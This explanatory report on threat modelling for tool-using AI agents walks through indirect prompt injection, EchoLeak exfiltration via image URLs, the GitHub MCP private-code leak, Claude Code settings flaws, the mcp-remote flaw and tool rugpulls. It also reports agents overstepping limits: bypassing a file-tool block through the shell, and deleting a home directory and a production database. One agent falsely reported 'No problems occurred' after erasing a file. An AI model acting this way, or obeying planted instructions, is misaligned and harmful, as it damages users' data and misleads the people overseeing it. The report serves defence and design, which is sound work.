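# Threat modelling for AI agents with tools, credentials and file access: how they fail and how they are exploited

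## What an agent can do once it holds tools and credentials

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses which tools to call and acts on the results. It can edit a file or run a command directly, whereas a chatbot returns text and leaves the user to decide what to do with it. The most familiar agents write software. Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI, Cursor and several rivals read and change a programmer's project, run its tests and install whatever it needs, often on the programmer's own computer. People also use agents for system administration, data analysis and everyday computing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, and notes that one agent may run hundreds of file operations and commands with its user's privileges.

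The language model inside an agent only produces text, so it cannot open a file or send a message by itself. The software around it, which engineers call the harness, gives the model a list of tools, executes the tool calls it writes, and applies permission rules. In Anthropic's terms, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model. The same model can be harmless in one harness and dangerous in another, because the harness and the machine it runs on determine what the model's tool calls can access.

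### One pass through the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows a small request through OpenAI's Codex agent. A user asks it to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the text file that introduces the project.

Codex first assembles the context, meaning all the text the model sees when it chooses its next step. The context contains general instructions, definitions of the available tools, a description of the permissions in force, any standing instructions from the user, the current folder, and the user's request. The model answers with a tool call, a structured request that names the shell tool and gives a command to print the README. The harness checks the call against its rules, runs it, appends the output to the context, and sends the full context back to the model. The model then chooses again, and might edit the file or read another one first. The loop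 ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of a tool call. That message may be only one line long, and the main output of the turn is the changes made on the disk.

The README's text is now in the same context as the user's request. Codex labels each message with a role that indicates how much weight the model should give it. These labels guide the model, but no program enforces them. If the README contains an instruction, the model may follow it.

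When a session grows too long for the model's context, the harness compacts the history, replacing it with a shorter version. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost this way. Zhong and colleagues found 28 reports in which compaction had removed a user's instruction, and 38 in which the model ignored an instruction that was still in its context.

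How the harness checks an agent's actions depends on the product and its settings. In Claude Code's manual mode, the user approves file edits and most shell commands one at a time. In auto mode, Anthropic's default for interactive terminal sessions, a second model reviews actions and blocks the ones it judges unsafe. Codex users can answer approval requests themselves, pass eligible ones to a reviewer agent, or set the approval policy to "never", as OpenAI documents. Programmers call running without any approvals "YOLO mode". According to Zhong and colleagues, people use it to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

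### File tools, the shell and outside services

Built-in file tools read, write and search files. The harness implements them, so it can check exactly which file each call concerns and block the call if necessary. A rule such as "never read this folder" works well here.

The shell accepts a line of text and runs any program on the computer, so programmers and agents can use it to start compilers, test suites, package installers and deployment scripts. Anthropic writes, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." The shell matters more than any other tool because an operating system normally grants permissions to accounts, and a command that the agent starts runs under the user's account. It can delete the user's photographs or log in to any server for which the user keeps a key. According to Anthropic's security documentation, Claude Code's file tools need the user's approval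 to go outside the project folder in manual mode, but a shell command that the user approves can write anywhere the user's account can.

Rules on an agent's file tools do not apply to its shell. In 77 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, this gap contributed to the misuse or was itself the reported weakness. For instance, a harness would refuse to read a file through the built-in tool, and the agent would print the same file with a shell command. The agent may not be evading the rule on purpose, only trying another way to complete a failed step. Sandboxes and filters on command text limit what the shell can do, with mixed success.

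Agents sometimes use the shell when they do not need it. In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026) gave a GPT-5.1 agent five tools and a task that needed only file reading and writing. The agent went beyond the task's scope in four of ten runs. Ten runs with one model show that this happens, but they are too little evidence to estimate reliably how often.

Other tools call services such as a web search, a cloud provider or a company's ticketing system. Their effects occur on someone else's computer, where the harness on the user's machine cannot inspect or undo them.

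Many of these services reach the agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). MCP saves developers from writing a separate connection for every tool. The Agentic AI Foundation describes it as one shared contract between models and outside tools, data and execution environments. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents under that contract, such as one that queries a database. The July 2026 specification describes these tools as "model-controlled", which means that the model can find and call them based on its own reading of the task (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The specification recommends a human in the loop but leaves the form of supervision to each product.

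An MCP server supplies its own code and text. Bolin notes that Codex applies its sandbox only to its own shell tool, so MCP servers must enforce their own safeguards, and that a server can change its list of tools during a session. Anthropic reviews servers against listing criteria before adding them to its directory, but it does not audit their security.

A skill is a bundle of instructions and scripts that an agent loads to learn a task. Claude Code shows the model a short description of each skill at the start of a session and loads the rest when the model uses it. The skill's author therefore writes part of the model's context, and may also supply code that the agent will run.

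### How an agent comes to hold credentials

A credential is a password, key or token that lets its holder use an account or service. An agent can often use one because the program it runs in already has access to it. Users seldom give an agent a credential for a particular job.

Developers often put keys in environment variables, which are named settings that a program passes on to every program it starts, so that their tools can log in without asking. Goel lists these variables, together with secret files that operators attach to a virtual machine or container, as the way cloud-hosted agents get their access. Credentials are also commonly kept in configuration files, and cloud keys and the SSH keys that open remote servers sit in well-known folders under the user's home directory. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, even sandboxed commands in Claude Code can by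 default read those folders and inherit any credentials in the environment variables. On Linux, Claude Code keeps its own keys in a file that only the user's account can read, which keeps out other people on the machine but does not by itself stop a command that the agent runs as the user.

Browsers hold a third kind of credential. When a person signs in to a website, the browser stores a token that the site accepts in place of the password on later visits. An agent that operates the same browser acts as that person on every site where they are signed in, without needing their password.

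Security engineers call permission of this sort ambient authority, because a program gets it from where it runs. It is convenient and hard to give up, but there are alternatives. In the cloud sessions that Anthropic hosts, the user's GitHub credential never enters the machine where the agent works. A proxy server attaches it to outgoing requests, and the agent's machine holds only a short-lived credential for that session. The agent therefore cannot leak the user's GitHub credential, though it can still push bad code to any branch that the repository's rules leave open.

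### With an attacker and without one

An attacker can make the agent misuse this access, but the agent can also misuse it when nobody is attacking. Confusing the two cases leads to odd conclusions about which defence would have helped.

One of the two main ways attackers get in is prompt injection, in which the model follows text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction from its user. The text may be in a web page, a bug report or a project file. The attacker doesn't need access to the user's computer, only a place to write something the agent will read. The agent then uses its legitimate authority for the attacker's purposes, and security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy.

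An untrusted component is a package, tool server or skill that the user installs and that is malicious or later becomes so. Its code can do harm without misleading the model. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that runs an ordinary build command on a project with a malicious dependency (third-party code that the project relies on). The dependency's build script reads the user's SSH key and alters the shell's configuration. The agent's choice was reasonable, and anyone reading the command would have approved it. A component can also both run harmful code and mislead the model, since an MCP server's tool descriptions enter the context too.

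When no attacker is involved, harm comes from a wrong choice, a hazard, or often both. A hazard is a feature of the environment that makes an ordinary action harmful, such as a test database that is also the live site's database. One agent in the reports tried to delete a file named `~`. In a shell, an unquoted tilde stands for the user's home directory, so the agent deleted the home directory. Another agent was asked to archive some files and deleted them instead.

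Zhong and colleagues traced 130 of their 290 reports at least partly to a wrong action by the model and 21 to prompt injection. These figures don't measure the relative danger of the two, because most of the reports came from issues filed on GitHub, the site where programmers share code, and people are more likely to notice and report a lost folder than a stolen key. Security researchers supplied the cases that the affected user never noticed, which typically involved credentials being sent off the machine. The counts do show that screening only for hostile text would miss much of the damage caused by the model's own mistakes. A limit on what a command can reach applies in either case, because the harness receives the same kind of tool call whether the model misread its task or followed an injected instruction.

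### Prevention, detection and recovery

Preventive controls, such as approval prompts, permission rules and sandboxes, aim to stop a harmful action before it takes effect. A sandbox limits which files, programs and network addresses an agent can reach. The operating system typically enforces these limits while a command runs, regardless of how the command was written. OpenAI starts Codex with network access off and, on a user's own machine, typically confines it to the current project. In Claude Code's sandbox, a command can write only inside the working folder by default and needs approval for each new network domain. This sandbox covers only shell commands, so Anthropic's *Sandbox environments* advises users who also want to contain the built-in tools and MCP servers to sandbox the whole Claude Code process.

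Detection means noticing that a harmful action is happening or has happened. Claude Code saves every message, tool call and result to a plain text file, which an investigator can read afterwards. The file records what a command printed, which can differ considerably from what the command did. One agent in Zhong and colleagues' collection reported "No problems occurred" right after it had erased a file.

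Recovery means undoing a harmful action or limiting its effects. Claude Code copies a file before editing it and can restore the old version, but Anthropic warns that this does not extend to databases, deployments or other remote systems. Some harm cannot be undone. Once a thief has read a key, the owner can only cancel and replace it. For this reason, Zhong and colleagues propose letting an agent change files freely, with every change reversible until the user accepts it, while restricting its access to secrets.

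### Kinds of evidence

What researchers know about these failures comes from several kinds of work, and they answer different questions.

- Analysis of the design works out from an agent's tools and permissions which harms are possible. It cannot give their frequency.
- Demonstrated attacks prove that a path works against a particular product and version, under conditions that the researcher arranged.
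- Field observation, such as a search for exposed keys or malicious packages, shows what attackers try and what users leave open. Thefts that nobody noticed stay out of the count.
- Benchmarks and red-team competitions measure the attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. They allow comparison between models, on tasks that someone invented.
- Case reports describe realised harm, damage that a real party suffered, in detail and usually from one side.
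- Incident catalogues show which failures recur among those that people report. Without a count of uneventful sessions they give no rate.
- Controlled replication reruns an incident in a copy of its environment and again in a matched control, a copy that lacks only the suspected cause. This is the best means of telling a cause from a coincidence.
- Tests of defences measure how much harm a safeguard stops and how much useful work it blocks. A good score means little for security unless the testers also tried an adaptive attack, one redesigned with knowledge of the defence.

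## Threat models drawn from how agents are built

A threat model describes how a system could come to harm, and engineers write it before anything goes wrong. They list the assets worth protecting, the actors who might damage them deliberately or by accident, and the entry points for those actors' input. They mark the trust boundaries, where data or requests pass from a less trusted party to a more trusted one. Then they work out which actions the system can take and what each could lead to.

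An agent's actions are harder to list than an ordinary program's, because the model chooses them as it goes. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, therefore concentrates on limits. The agent's reachable surface is everything it can read, change or contact. Its effective blast radius is the harm still possible once the controls are working. Its maximum completed effect is the most consequential thing it can finish before someone else has to make a decision. For example, if an agent reads customers' case files and drafts replies that a person must approve, it can't send a bad reply on its own. It may still be able to disclose what it read in the files some other way.

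Goel states the assumptions of such a model: the agent is benign but fallible, attackers can influence what it reads but cannot change its code, and the infrastructure works as designed. Any remaining harm comes from sound parts combined badly. The confused deputy, a problem much older than language models, is one such combination.

### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in its own system folder, so the engineers gave it permission to write anywhere in that folder.

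The company's billing file was in the same folder. One customer named that file as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which let it overwrite the file because the compiler had permission to write in that folder. This destroyed the billing information, which the customer had no right to change.

None of the obvious fixes worked. The compiler could not refuse to write outside the customer's own folder, because customers had good reasons to write elsewhere. Blocking the billing file by name would have left other sensitive files exposed. The problem, Hardy wrote, was that the compiler ran with "authority stemming from two sources", the customer's and its own, and had no way to state which one it was using. His solution was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. Under that scheme,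 the customer would have had to supply a capability for the billing file, which the customer did not have.

An agent that reads strangers' text while holding its user's authority gets into the same position in five steps:

1. The user starts the agent, which can now use the user's files, keys and accounts.
2. The user gives it a task that involves reading something a stranger wrote.
3. The harness puts the stranger's text into the context, alongside the user's request.
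4. The model writes a tool call. Nothing in the call records whose words prompted it.
5. The harness or the operating system checks whether the user may perform the action. The user may, so the action goes ahead.

Like the file name, the stranger's text has no permission of its own but takes effect with someone else's. In Goel's experiment, the agent went beyond its task in nine of ten runs when a repository file contained planted instructions.

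Capabilities protect AI agents less than they would have protected the compiler at Tymshare. The compiler wrote its statistics and its debugging output for separate purposes, so a programmer could attach the right capability to each. A model has no such separation. The programmer Simon Willison explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that all the text ends up in one sequence of tokens, and that models cannot reliably weigh instructions by where they came from. A narrow credential limits what a misled agent can reach, but the agent may still misuse the access it grants.

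The harness also cannot strip out everything that looks like an instruction, because some instructions are legitimate. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document that contains a request to send a finished report to a certain address. That request is material to summarise if the user wants a summary of the document, but a legitimate command if the user has asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions.

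The remaining option is to reduce the agent's authority. Least privilege is the rule that a program gets only the permissions its task needs. Goel describes an agent as a tuple (M, T, E, P), for its model, tools, execution environment and privileges, and says the risk arises when P exceeds the minimum for the task and spreads through calls to T. The excess can come from the tools, as when an agent that only needs to edit files also has a shell, or from ambient authority, as when every command inherits a container's cloud keys. These problems need separate fixes, removing the shell tool and clearing the keys, so a designer has to check for both.

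A sandbox can also make an agent seem less privileged than it is. Many software teams test and deploy code with automated jobs called pipelines. An agent confined to a container may be able to start a pipeline that runs with production credentials. Goel calls this privilege amplification.

### Indirect prompt injection

Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs a visitor's input as a command. Early work assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker instead plants text where someone else's application will retrieve it. They demonstrated the attack on Bing's GPT-4 chat and on their own test applications. Their main observation was that retrieval blurs the line between data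 and instructions, so processing untrusted text becomes comparable to running untrusted code.

Greshake and colleagues also mapped the ways injected instructions can reach a model. An attacker can leave them on a web page or in a code repository for an application to retrieve, or send them directly in an email. A user may also paste them in unknowingly. A short instruction can direct the model to fetch a longer one, and images can carry instructions too. The researchers sorted the consequences by threat rather than by technique because they expected techniques to change faster. Their list included data theft, fraud, intrusion, denial of service, injections that persist in an application's memory, and injections that spread from one email assistant to the next.

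### Three conditions for data theft

According to Willison, an agent is exposed to data theft if it has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and can communicate externally. Users can check for this combination, which he calls the lethal trifecta, without knowing any attack technique. He writes that vendors have usually fixed such flaws in their own products by closing the outbound channel, but users who connect tools from several sources can recreate the combination without noticing.

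Some outbound channels are easy to miss. A tool that loads an image from a web address can leak data, as can one that sends email, because the address itself can carry stolen text. Willison doubts filters that claim to catch 95 per cent of attacks, since an attacker can phrase an instruction in endless ways. He advises people who assemble their own tools to avoid the combination altogether.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule with wider terms. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

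- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

A task that needs all three properties requires supervision by a person or some other reliable check. In each of Meta's examples, the agent gives up one property. A travel assistant keeps A and B but asks the user to confirm every booking. A research agent keeps A and C and works in a browser that isn't logged in to any account. An internal coding agent keeps B and C, and a filter lets it read only material from trusted authors.

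Completely removing one of Willison's conditions stops an injection from stealing data. An agent with no outbound channel can still destroy files on a stranger's instructions, a threat his conditions were never meant to cover. Meta's Rule of Two covers this kind of sabotage because its condition C includes changes of state. However, its protection depends on what the designer counts as sensitive under condition B. A designer who thinks only of secrets may leave out ordinary project files.

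Neither model covers accidents. The agent that deleted a home directory because of a file named `~` did so without hostile text or an outbound channel. Meta's rule allows an agent to have only B and C, which are enough for an accidental deletion. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not address agent mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a user may confirm a warning without reading it.

Malicious packages are another gap, because a filter on what enters the context does not cover the code that an installer runs. Memory is a subtler problem, because Meta applies its rule per session and treats a fresh context as a new start. Chang and colleagues describe an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that plants a rule in its long-term memory, and the assistant may later treat that rule as trusted guidance. One session could therefore read the untrusted text and a later one could act on it. Each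 session would stay within the limit of two properties unless the designer also treats memory as an untrusted input.

### A coding agent and a public bug report

Suppose a developer maintains an open-source project on GitHub and asks a coding agent to fix a bug that a stranger has reported. The agent runs on the developer's laptop, under the developer's account. It has file tools, a shell with network access, and a GitHub token that also gives access to the developer's private repositories. Its task is to reproduce the bug, change the code, run the tests and open a pull request (a proposed change for others to review).

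The assets include the private repositories, the GitHub token, the SSH and cloud keys in the home directory, the developer's personal files, and any database that the tests can reach. The public project is also an asset because other people install it.

Text written by strangers can enter the agent's context through the bug report, its comments and any page it links to. Packages bring in both text and code. The project's own files and test output also enter the context, and colleagues wrote many of them in good faith. The agent can affect systems outside the laptop by making network requests from the shell, publishing comments and pull requests, and starting any pipeline that runs when someone pushes code. It can also do lasting damage on the laptop without sending anything.

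A trust boundary separates the stranger's words from the developer's request, but no program enforces it inside the context. Software can enforce the boundaries around the project folder, the network and the repository's main branch. The table follows two attacks and one accident across these boundaries.

| | Private code leaks through the bug report | A package steals a key | The tests erase live data |
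|---|---|---|---|
| **Source** | A stranger adds an instruction to the report, disguised as a step for reproducing the fault | A stranger takes over a package that the project depends on | A colleague once pointed the test settings at the live database |
| **Context** | The report, next to the developer's request | The package's name and ordinary installer output | A failing test and an error about leftover records |
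| **Tool call** | Read a private repository, then open a public pull request with its contents | Install the project's dependencies | Reset the test database and run the tests again |
| **Effect** | Anyone can read the private code | The installer's script sends an SSH key to the stranger | Customers' records disappear |
| **Where to cut it** | A token for this repository only; review before anything becomes public | Approved package versions; installation in a sandbox without keys | A separate test database; a login that the live database rejects; backups |

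Keeping strangers' text from the agent could in principle prevent the leak, but then the agent could not fix a bug that a stranger reported. Limiting the network to approved sites would not help much, because the code leaves through GitHub, which the task requires. Willison cites a real exploit of this kind against GitHub's own MCP server, which combined all three conditions in one tool. A token that grants access only to the public repository prevents the leak even if the model follows the planted instruction.

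The package theft works like the malicious build script that Zhong and colleagues describe, so better judgement by the model would hardly help. The sandbox has to keep the installer away from the keys. If the sandbox fails, the developer may notice the theft in a record of network connections in time to replace the key.

An approval prompt would do little to protect the database. The developer would see a request to reset the test database and probably agree, since the live site appears in neither the command nor the agent's explanation. A separate login for testing removes the hazard whatever the model does, and a developer without one needs a backup.

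OpenAI works through a similar case, in which a coding agent finds instructions in a private repository to install an unapproved package and switch off a security test. In its guide, repository policies block the unsafe change, and the agent can propose a fix but not merge it. The agent may still waste time or suggest something harmful. OpenAI considers the design successful if it stops the attempt before production, which is a more realistic aim than a model that never tries.

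### STRIDE, the OWASP list and ATLAS

Security engineers use checklists because nobody can be sure of thinking of every path unaided. STRIDE, which predates agents, is named after six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. *ThreatForest* (2026) explains that engineers apply the six to a data-flow diagram. In the bug-report example, they would draw an arrow from the report to the model and another from the model to the shell, then check whether any of the six could happen at each arrow. The method suits any system that can be drawn as a diagram, but it relies on the engineer already knowing that a bug report can steer a model.

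The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications supplies that kind of knowledge. OWASP is an open community that publishes security guidance, and the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025) drew on more than 100 contributors for the list. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, sets out the ten risks:

- goal hijack
- tool misuse
- identity and privilege abuse
- supply-chain vulnerabilities
- unexpected code execution
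- memory and context poisoning
- insecure communication between agents
- cascading failures
- exploitation of users' trust
- rogue agents

The leak through the bug report fits at least the first three. This overlap is harmless when the list serves as a reminder of what to look for, but it would confuse anyone using the list to count incidents.

The list does not classify accidents well. An agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a production database, and Sotiropoulos places this under "rogue agents", a heading that also covers compromised agents and agents that collude or copy themselves. An old setting alone can cause the database reset in the table, without a rogue agent, so a developer who started from that heading could easily look for the wrong remedy.

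MITRE ATLAS, from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, is a knowledge base of what adversaries do to AI systems and how defenders can respond. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that a recent project added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. The security company Zenity describes one technique, in which an attacker sends stolen data out through an agent's own tools by hiding it in the parameters of a call that looks legitimate. The pull request in the example uses this technique.

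This level of detail suits people who investigate or try to detect attacks. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how the ATLAS team mapped incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and looked for chokepoint techniques that attackers relied on. Defending against one of these techniques may interrupt several attacks. But ATLAS deals with adversaries, so the database reset is outside its scope.

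The three aids work best together. STRIDE requires the engineer to go through the whole diagram, the OWASP list covers what could go wrong at each point, and ATLAS gives examples of how attackers have done it or might. *STRIDE-AI* (2026) combines ATLAS, an older OWASP list and the risk framework of the US standards institute NIST in a six-phase assessment. In its single case study, the safeguards chosen this way cut attack success from 80 to 15 per cent, but the study does not show whether another method would have led to different safeguards.

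### One label, several defences

Several works from 2026 object to sorting threats by type of attack. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, argues that such lists do not tell a designer where to put a control. For example, surveys may use "adversarial inputs" for both a poisoned document in an agent's memory and an input mathematically tuned against the model, though a defender handles the first where the agent stores memories and the second in the model itself. Chu instead proposes sorting threats by seven layers of an agent system and by four time scales, which separate immediate attacks from those that take effect sessions later.

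Chu sorted 116 papers on this grid and found no published defence in seven of its 28 cells, three of which contain documented attacks. One person did the sorting and nobody checked it independently, so the exact counts are uncertain. The gaps also show where researchers have published little, and companies may have defences they have not described.

Chang and colleagues make the same objection within prompt injection alone. They describe an injection along nine dimensions, and admit a dimension only if a change in it affects which defences work. Four of them show how much the planted instruction in the bug report could vary:

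- It may be visible on the page or sit in a comment that the browser does not display. A developer who reads the report first can catch only the visible one.
- It may be complete in itself or split between the report and a linked page. A filter that examines each text separately may find nothing wrong with either half.
- It may apply at once or only when the user later makes a certain request. Some defences try the agent on a substitute task, which may not meet the condition.
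- It may aim at one action or at the agent's memory. Limits on untrusted sources can stop the action, but a stored rule may come back with a trusted label, so the memory needs controls of its own.

A product said to block prompt injection may handle one version of each pair and miss the other, so it is worth asking the vendor which versions it tested.

Finer distinctions can make a taxonomy grow until nobody uses it. *SoK* (2026), another taxonomy of injections, adds a class only if the class works through a new mechanism, needs a distinct defence, and recurs in at least three independent public sources or disclosed incidents. The recurrence requirement excludes purely theoretical attacks, but it also delays recognition of new ones.

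### Possible paths and likely ones

An agent's design doesn't show how many strangers plant instructions in bug reports, or how many projects have test settings that point at a live database, so the three columns in the table may not be equally important even though they look it. ATLAS now has a filter that separates emerging techniques from mature ones, which helps defenders set priorities but doesn't show how often each technique is used.

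The developer in the example therefore cannot rank the three paths by likelihood. Narrower credentials are still a sensible first step, because they can interrupt all three.

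## Attacks demonstrated on shipped products

Since 2025, security researchers have carried out several such attacks on products already in use. They typically work with their own accounts and files, plant something an outsider could plant, and then use the product as a customer would.

A successful demonstration proves that the attack was possible in the version and settings tested, but not that criminals use it. Only a rerun can show whether current models still follow the planted text. Researchers mostly publish the attempts that worked, so their reports give no success rate. Many of these researchers work for companies that sell protection against the flaws they describe.

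### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security told Microsoft that an attacker could steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending a single email. Copilot answers employees' questions using their mail, stored files, internal sites and Teams chats. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes the attack. The attacker sends an employee an email that contains instructions. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal material. The model follows the instructions and puts the most sensitive information it can see into the web address of an image. The employee's browser loads the image automatically, which sends the information to the attacker's server.

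The attack got past all three of Microsoft's safeguards on this path. A classifier screened incoming text for injected instructions, but Aim had worded the email as a request to the employee and never mentioned AI. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed some ways of writing them. The browser loaded images only from approved domains, but one of these hosted a Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request. A list of approved domains therefore stops data from leaving this way only if none of the approved services forwards it elsewhere.

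The leak was possible because Copilot had permission to read whatever the employee could read, and because its answers could load images. Copilot could not send email by itself, and the attack did not need it to.

Aim called the attack "zero-click" because the employee did not have to click anything. The employee did have to ask Copilot something that led it to retrieve the email, so *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) assumes a victim who uses Copilot at least occasionally. Aim's test email covered many workplace topics, which made Copilot more likely to retrieve it.

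Aim's accounts differ on whether organisations using Copilot could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, to the best of Aim's knowledge, administrators had no setting that could have prevented the attack. Aim Security's *EchoLeak*, a question-and-answer page, says that organisations can configure Copilot to ignore external email. That setting would presumably have kept the attacker's email out, but it would also stop Copilot from using emails from customers or suppliers in its answers.

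Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, without customers having to do anything. The public advisory followed on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711, its number in a public catalogue of software flaws. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft found no evidence that attackers had exploited the flaw. This finding depends on Microsoft's own records, because victims would have had little to report. The attack email told Copilot not to mention it, and the leak looked at most like a broken image.

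Reddy and Gujral nevertheless call EchoLeak the first known case in which someone weaponised prompt injection to take data from a production system. The evidence they cite shows data leaking only in the researchers' own tests. Willison's (2025) note *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, which has the same title as Ravia's report, describes the technique as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

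### Private code in a public pull request

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates the kind of leak in the bug-report example, using GitHub's official MCP server. The researchers set up an account with a public repository for a small Pacman game and several private repositories. They posted an issue (GitHub's term for a bug report or request) on the public repository, as any GitHub user could. Then they asked Claude 4 Opus, in the Claude Desktop app, to look at the open issues.

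The model read the planted issue, fetched information from the private repositories and published it in a pull request on the public repository. The pull request disclosed details of private projects, the account owner's plan to move to South America, and a salary. The researchers had created this information for the test, so nobody was harmed.

The agent could access the private repositories as well as the public one. By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call, so a careful user could have refused. Invariant notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking individual actions. For these users, asking about the open issues is enough to start the leak.

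Invariant calls this a critical vulnerability in the GitHub MCP server, but says that the server's code is not at fault and that GitHub alone cannot patch the problem. It recommends restricting the agent to the repositories it needs, and offers its own product, which can limit each session to one repository. That limit would stop the leak even if the model followed the instructions in the issue, but it would also block legitimate work across two repositories.

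Invariant says the problem affects any agent that uses the server, whatever its model, though its experiments focused on Claude Desktop with Claude 4 Opus. Any agent with the same token has the same access, but other models would need separate tests to show whether they follow the planted issue.

Coding agents that run in automated pipelines raise a similar problem. *Agent Authenticator* (Santhanalakshmi Ganesan, 2026) summarises a 2026 disclosure called "Comment and Control", in which a crafted pull-request title hijacked several such agents and they leaked the repository's secrets through the site that hosted the code. The agents treated the title as an instruction and had access to the secrets in their environment. The summary is second-hand and gives no affected versions or fixes, so it is weaker evidence than Invariant's own account. The paper also lists Invariant's demonstration as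 a "documented incident", alongside malicious packages that stole credentials from real developers.

### Settings that ran when a project opened

EchoLeak and the GitHub leak both required a model to follow instructions in a stranger's text. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes three flaws in Claude Code that did not require this, because the harness itself carried out the harmful step.

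Claude Code reads some settings from a file in the project so that everyone on a team gets the same setup. Anyone who can change the repository can also change those settings for others. When a user started Claude Code in an unfamiliar folder, it showed a trust dialog where the user could choose whether to proceed. Donenfeld and Vanunu, of the security company Check Point, tested what the settings could do before and just after the user made that choice.

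| Setting in the project | Effect | What the user had done | Anthropic's fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hooks, commands that run automatically at set points | Ran a command on the user's computer | Started Claude Code and accepted the dialog | A clearer warning, August 2025 |
| Automatic approval of MCP servers (CVE-2025-59536) | Ran a server's start-up command | Started Claude Code, with the dialog still open | No server starts before the user approves, September 2025 |
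| The address for requests to Anthropic (CVE-2026-21852) | Sent the user's API key to another server | Started Claude Code, with the dialog still open | No requests before the user accepts the dialog, December 2025 |

Claude Code required the user's consent before it started a project's MCP servers, but CVE-2025-59536 allowed a setting in the project itself to supply that consent. Researchers first used the flaw to open the calculator app while the trust dialog was still unanswered, then to take full control of a test machine. The commands ran with the permissions of the user's account.

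The CVE record (MITRE, 2025) lists Claude Code versions before 1.0.111 as vulnerable. The victim had to start Claude Code in an untrusted folder, an ordinary step for a developer trying out someone else's project. Users with automatic updates received the fix automatically. The record gives exploitation as "none", but that assessment dates from 3 October 2025, the day Anthropic disclosed the flaw, so it does not rule out later attacks.

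In CVE-2026-21852, which Anthropic published in January 2026, Claude Code sent its first requests before the user had answered the dialog, and every request carried the user's API key. Whoever received the key could run up charges on the account and read, delete or add files in a workspace the victim shared with colleagues. Donenfeld and Vanunu demonstrated the file access in their own workspace and report no real victims.

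With the fixes for CVE-2025-59536 and CVE-2026-21852, nothing happens until the user agrees. The fix for hooks still relies on the user reading the warning.

An attacker could spread such settings through a pull request, a useful-looking sample project or a colleague's compromised account. Donenfeld and Vanunu note that developers tend to treat settings as metadata and review them less carefully than code. Santhanalakshmi Ganesan mentions other exploits from 2025 and 2026 against coding agents, including settings files that bypassed trust prompts and branch names that leaked tokens. The paper attributes these exploits to controls that run inside the agent and can be disabled by content from the repository.

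### A flaw in the connecting software

Some AI applications can connect only to MCP servers on the same computer. The open-source program mcp-remote lets them use servers elsewhere (SC Media, *Critical mcp-remote flaw could enable RCE when connecting AI clients*). The security company JFrog (2025) announced in July that a hostile server could make mcp-remote run commands on the user's computer. The flaw, CVE-2025-6514, received a severity score of 9.6 out of 10.

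When a user connects an application such as Claude Desktop to a hostile server through mcp-remote, the attacker's command runs on the user's machine. The model does not have to read a planted instruction or call one of the server's tools. The attack works because mcp-remote is an ordinary program that runs with the user's permissions. A sandbox that covers only the agent's shell commands would not contain it.

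An attacker can exploit the flaw only if the user connects to a server, but the intended server need not be hostile. SC Media reports that a local attacker who intercepts the connection could also exploit the flaw, so choosing reputable servers reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

SecurityBrief Asia's *Critical mcp-remote flaw lets attackers hijack AI client systems* (2025) reports that the flaw affects versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 and is fixed in 0.1.16. It describes the flaw as the first documented case of an untrusted MCP server gaining full code execution on a client's machine "via a real-world scenario". That phrase does not necessarily mean that attackers had used the flaw. MITRE's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025) lists exploitation as "none", but that assessment dates from the day of disclosure.

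### Tools that change after approval

A server can also work normally until users trust it, then become harmful. CrowdStrike's *How Agentic Tool Chain Attacks Threaten AI Agent Security* (2026) calls this a "rugpull" and gives a hypothetical example. Weeks after a team adopts a tool that fetches data, someone who controls its server adds a hidden step that sends data elsewhere before returning the usual results. The agent starts using the new version automatically, without any action from the user beyond the original approval.

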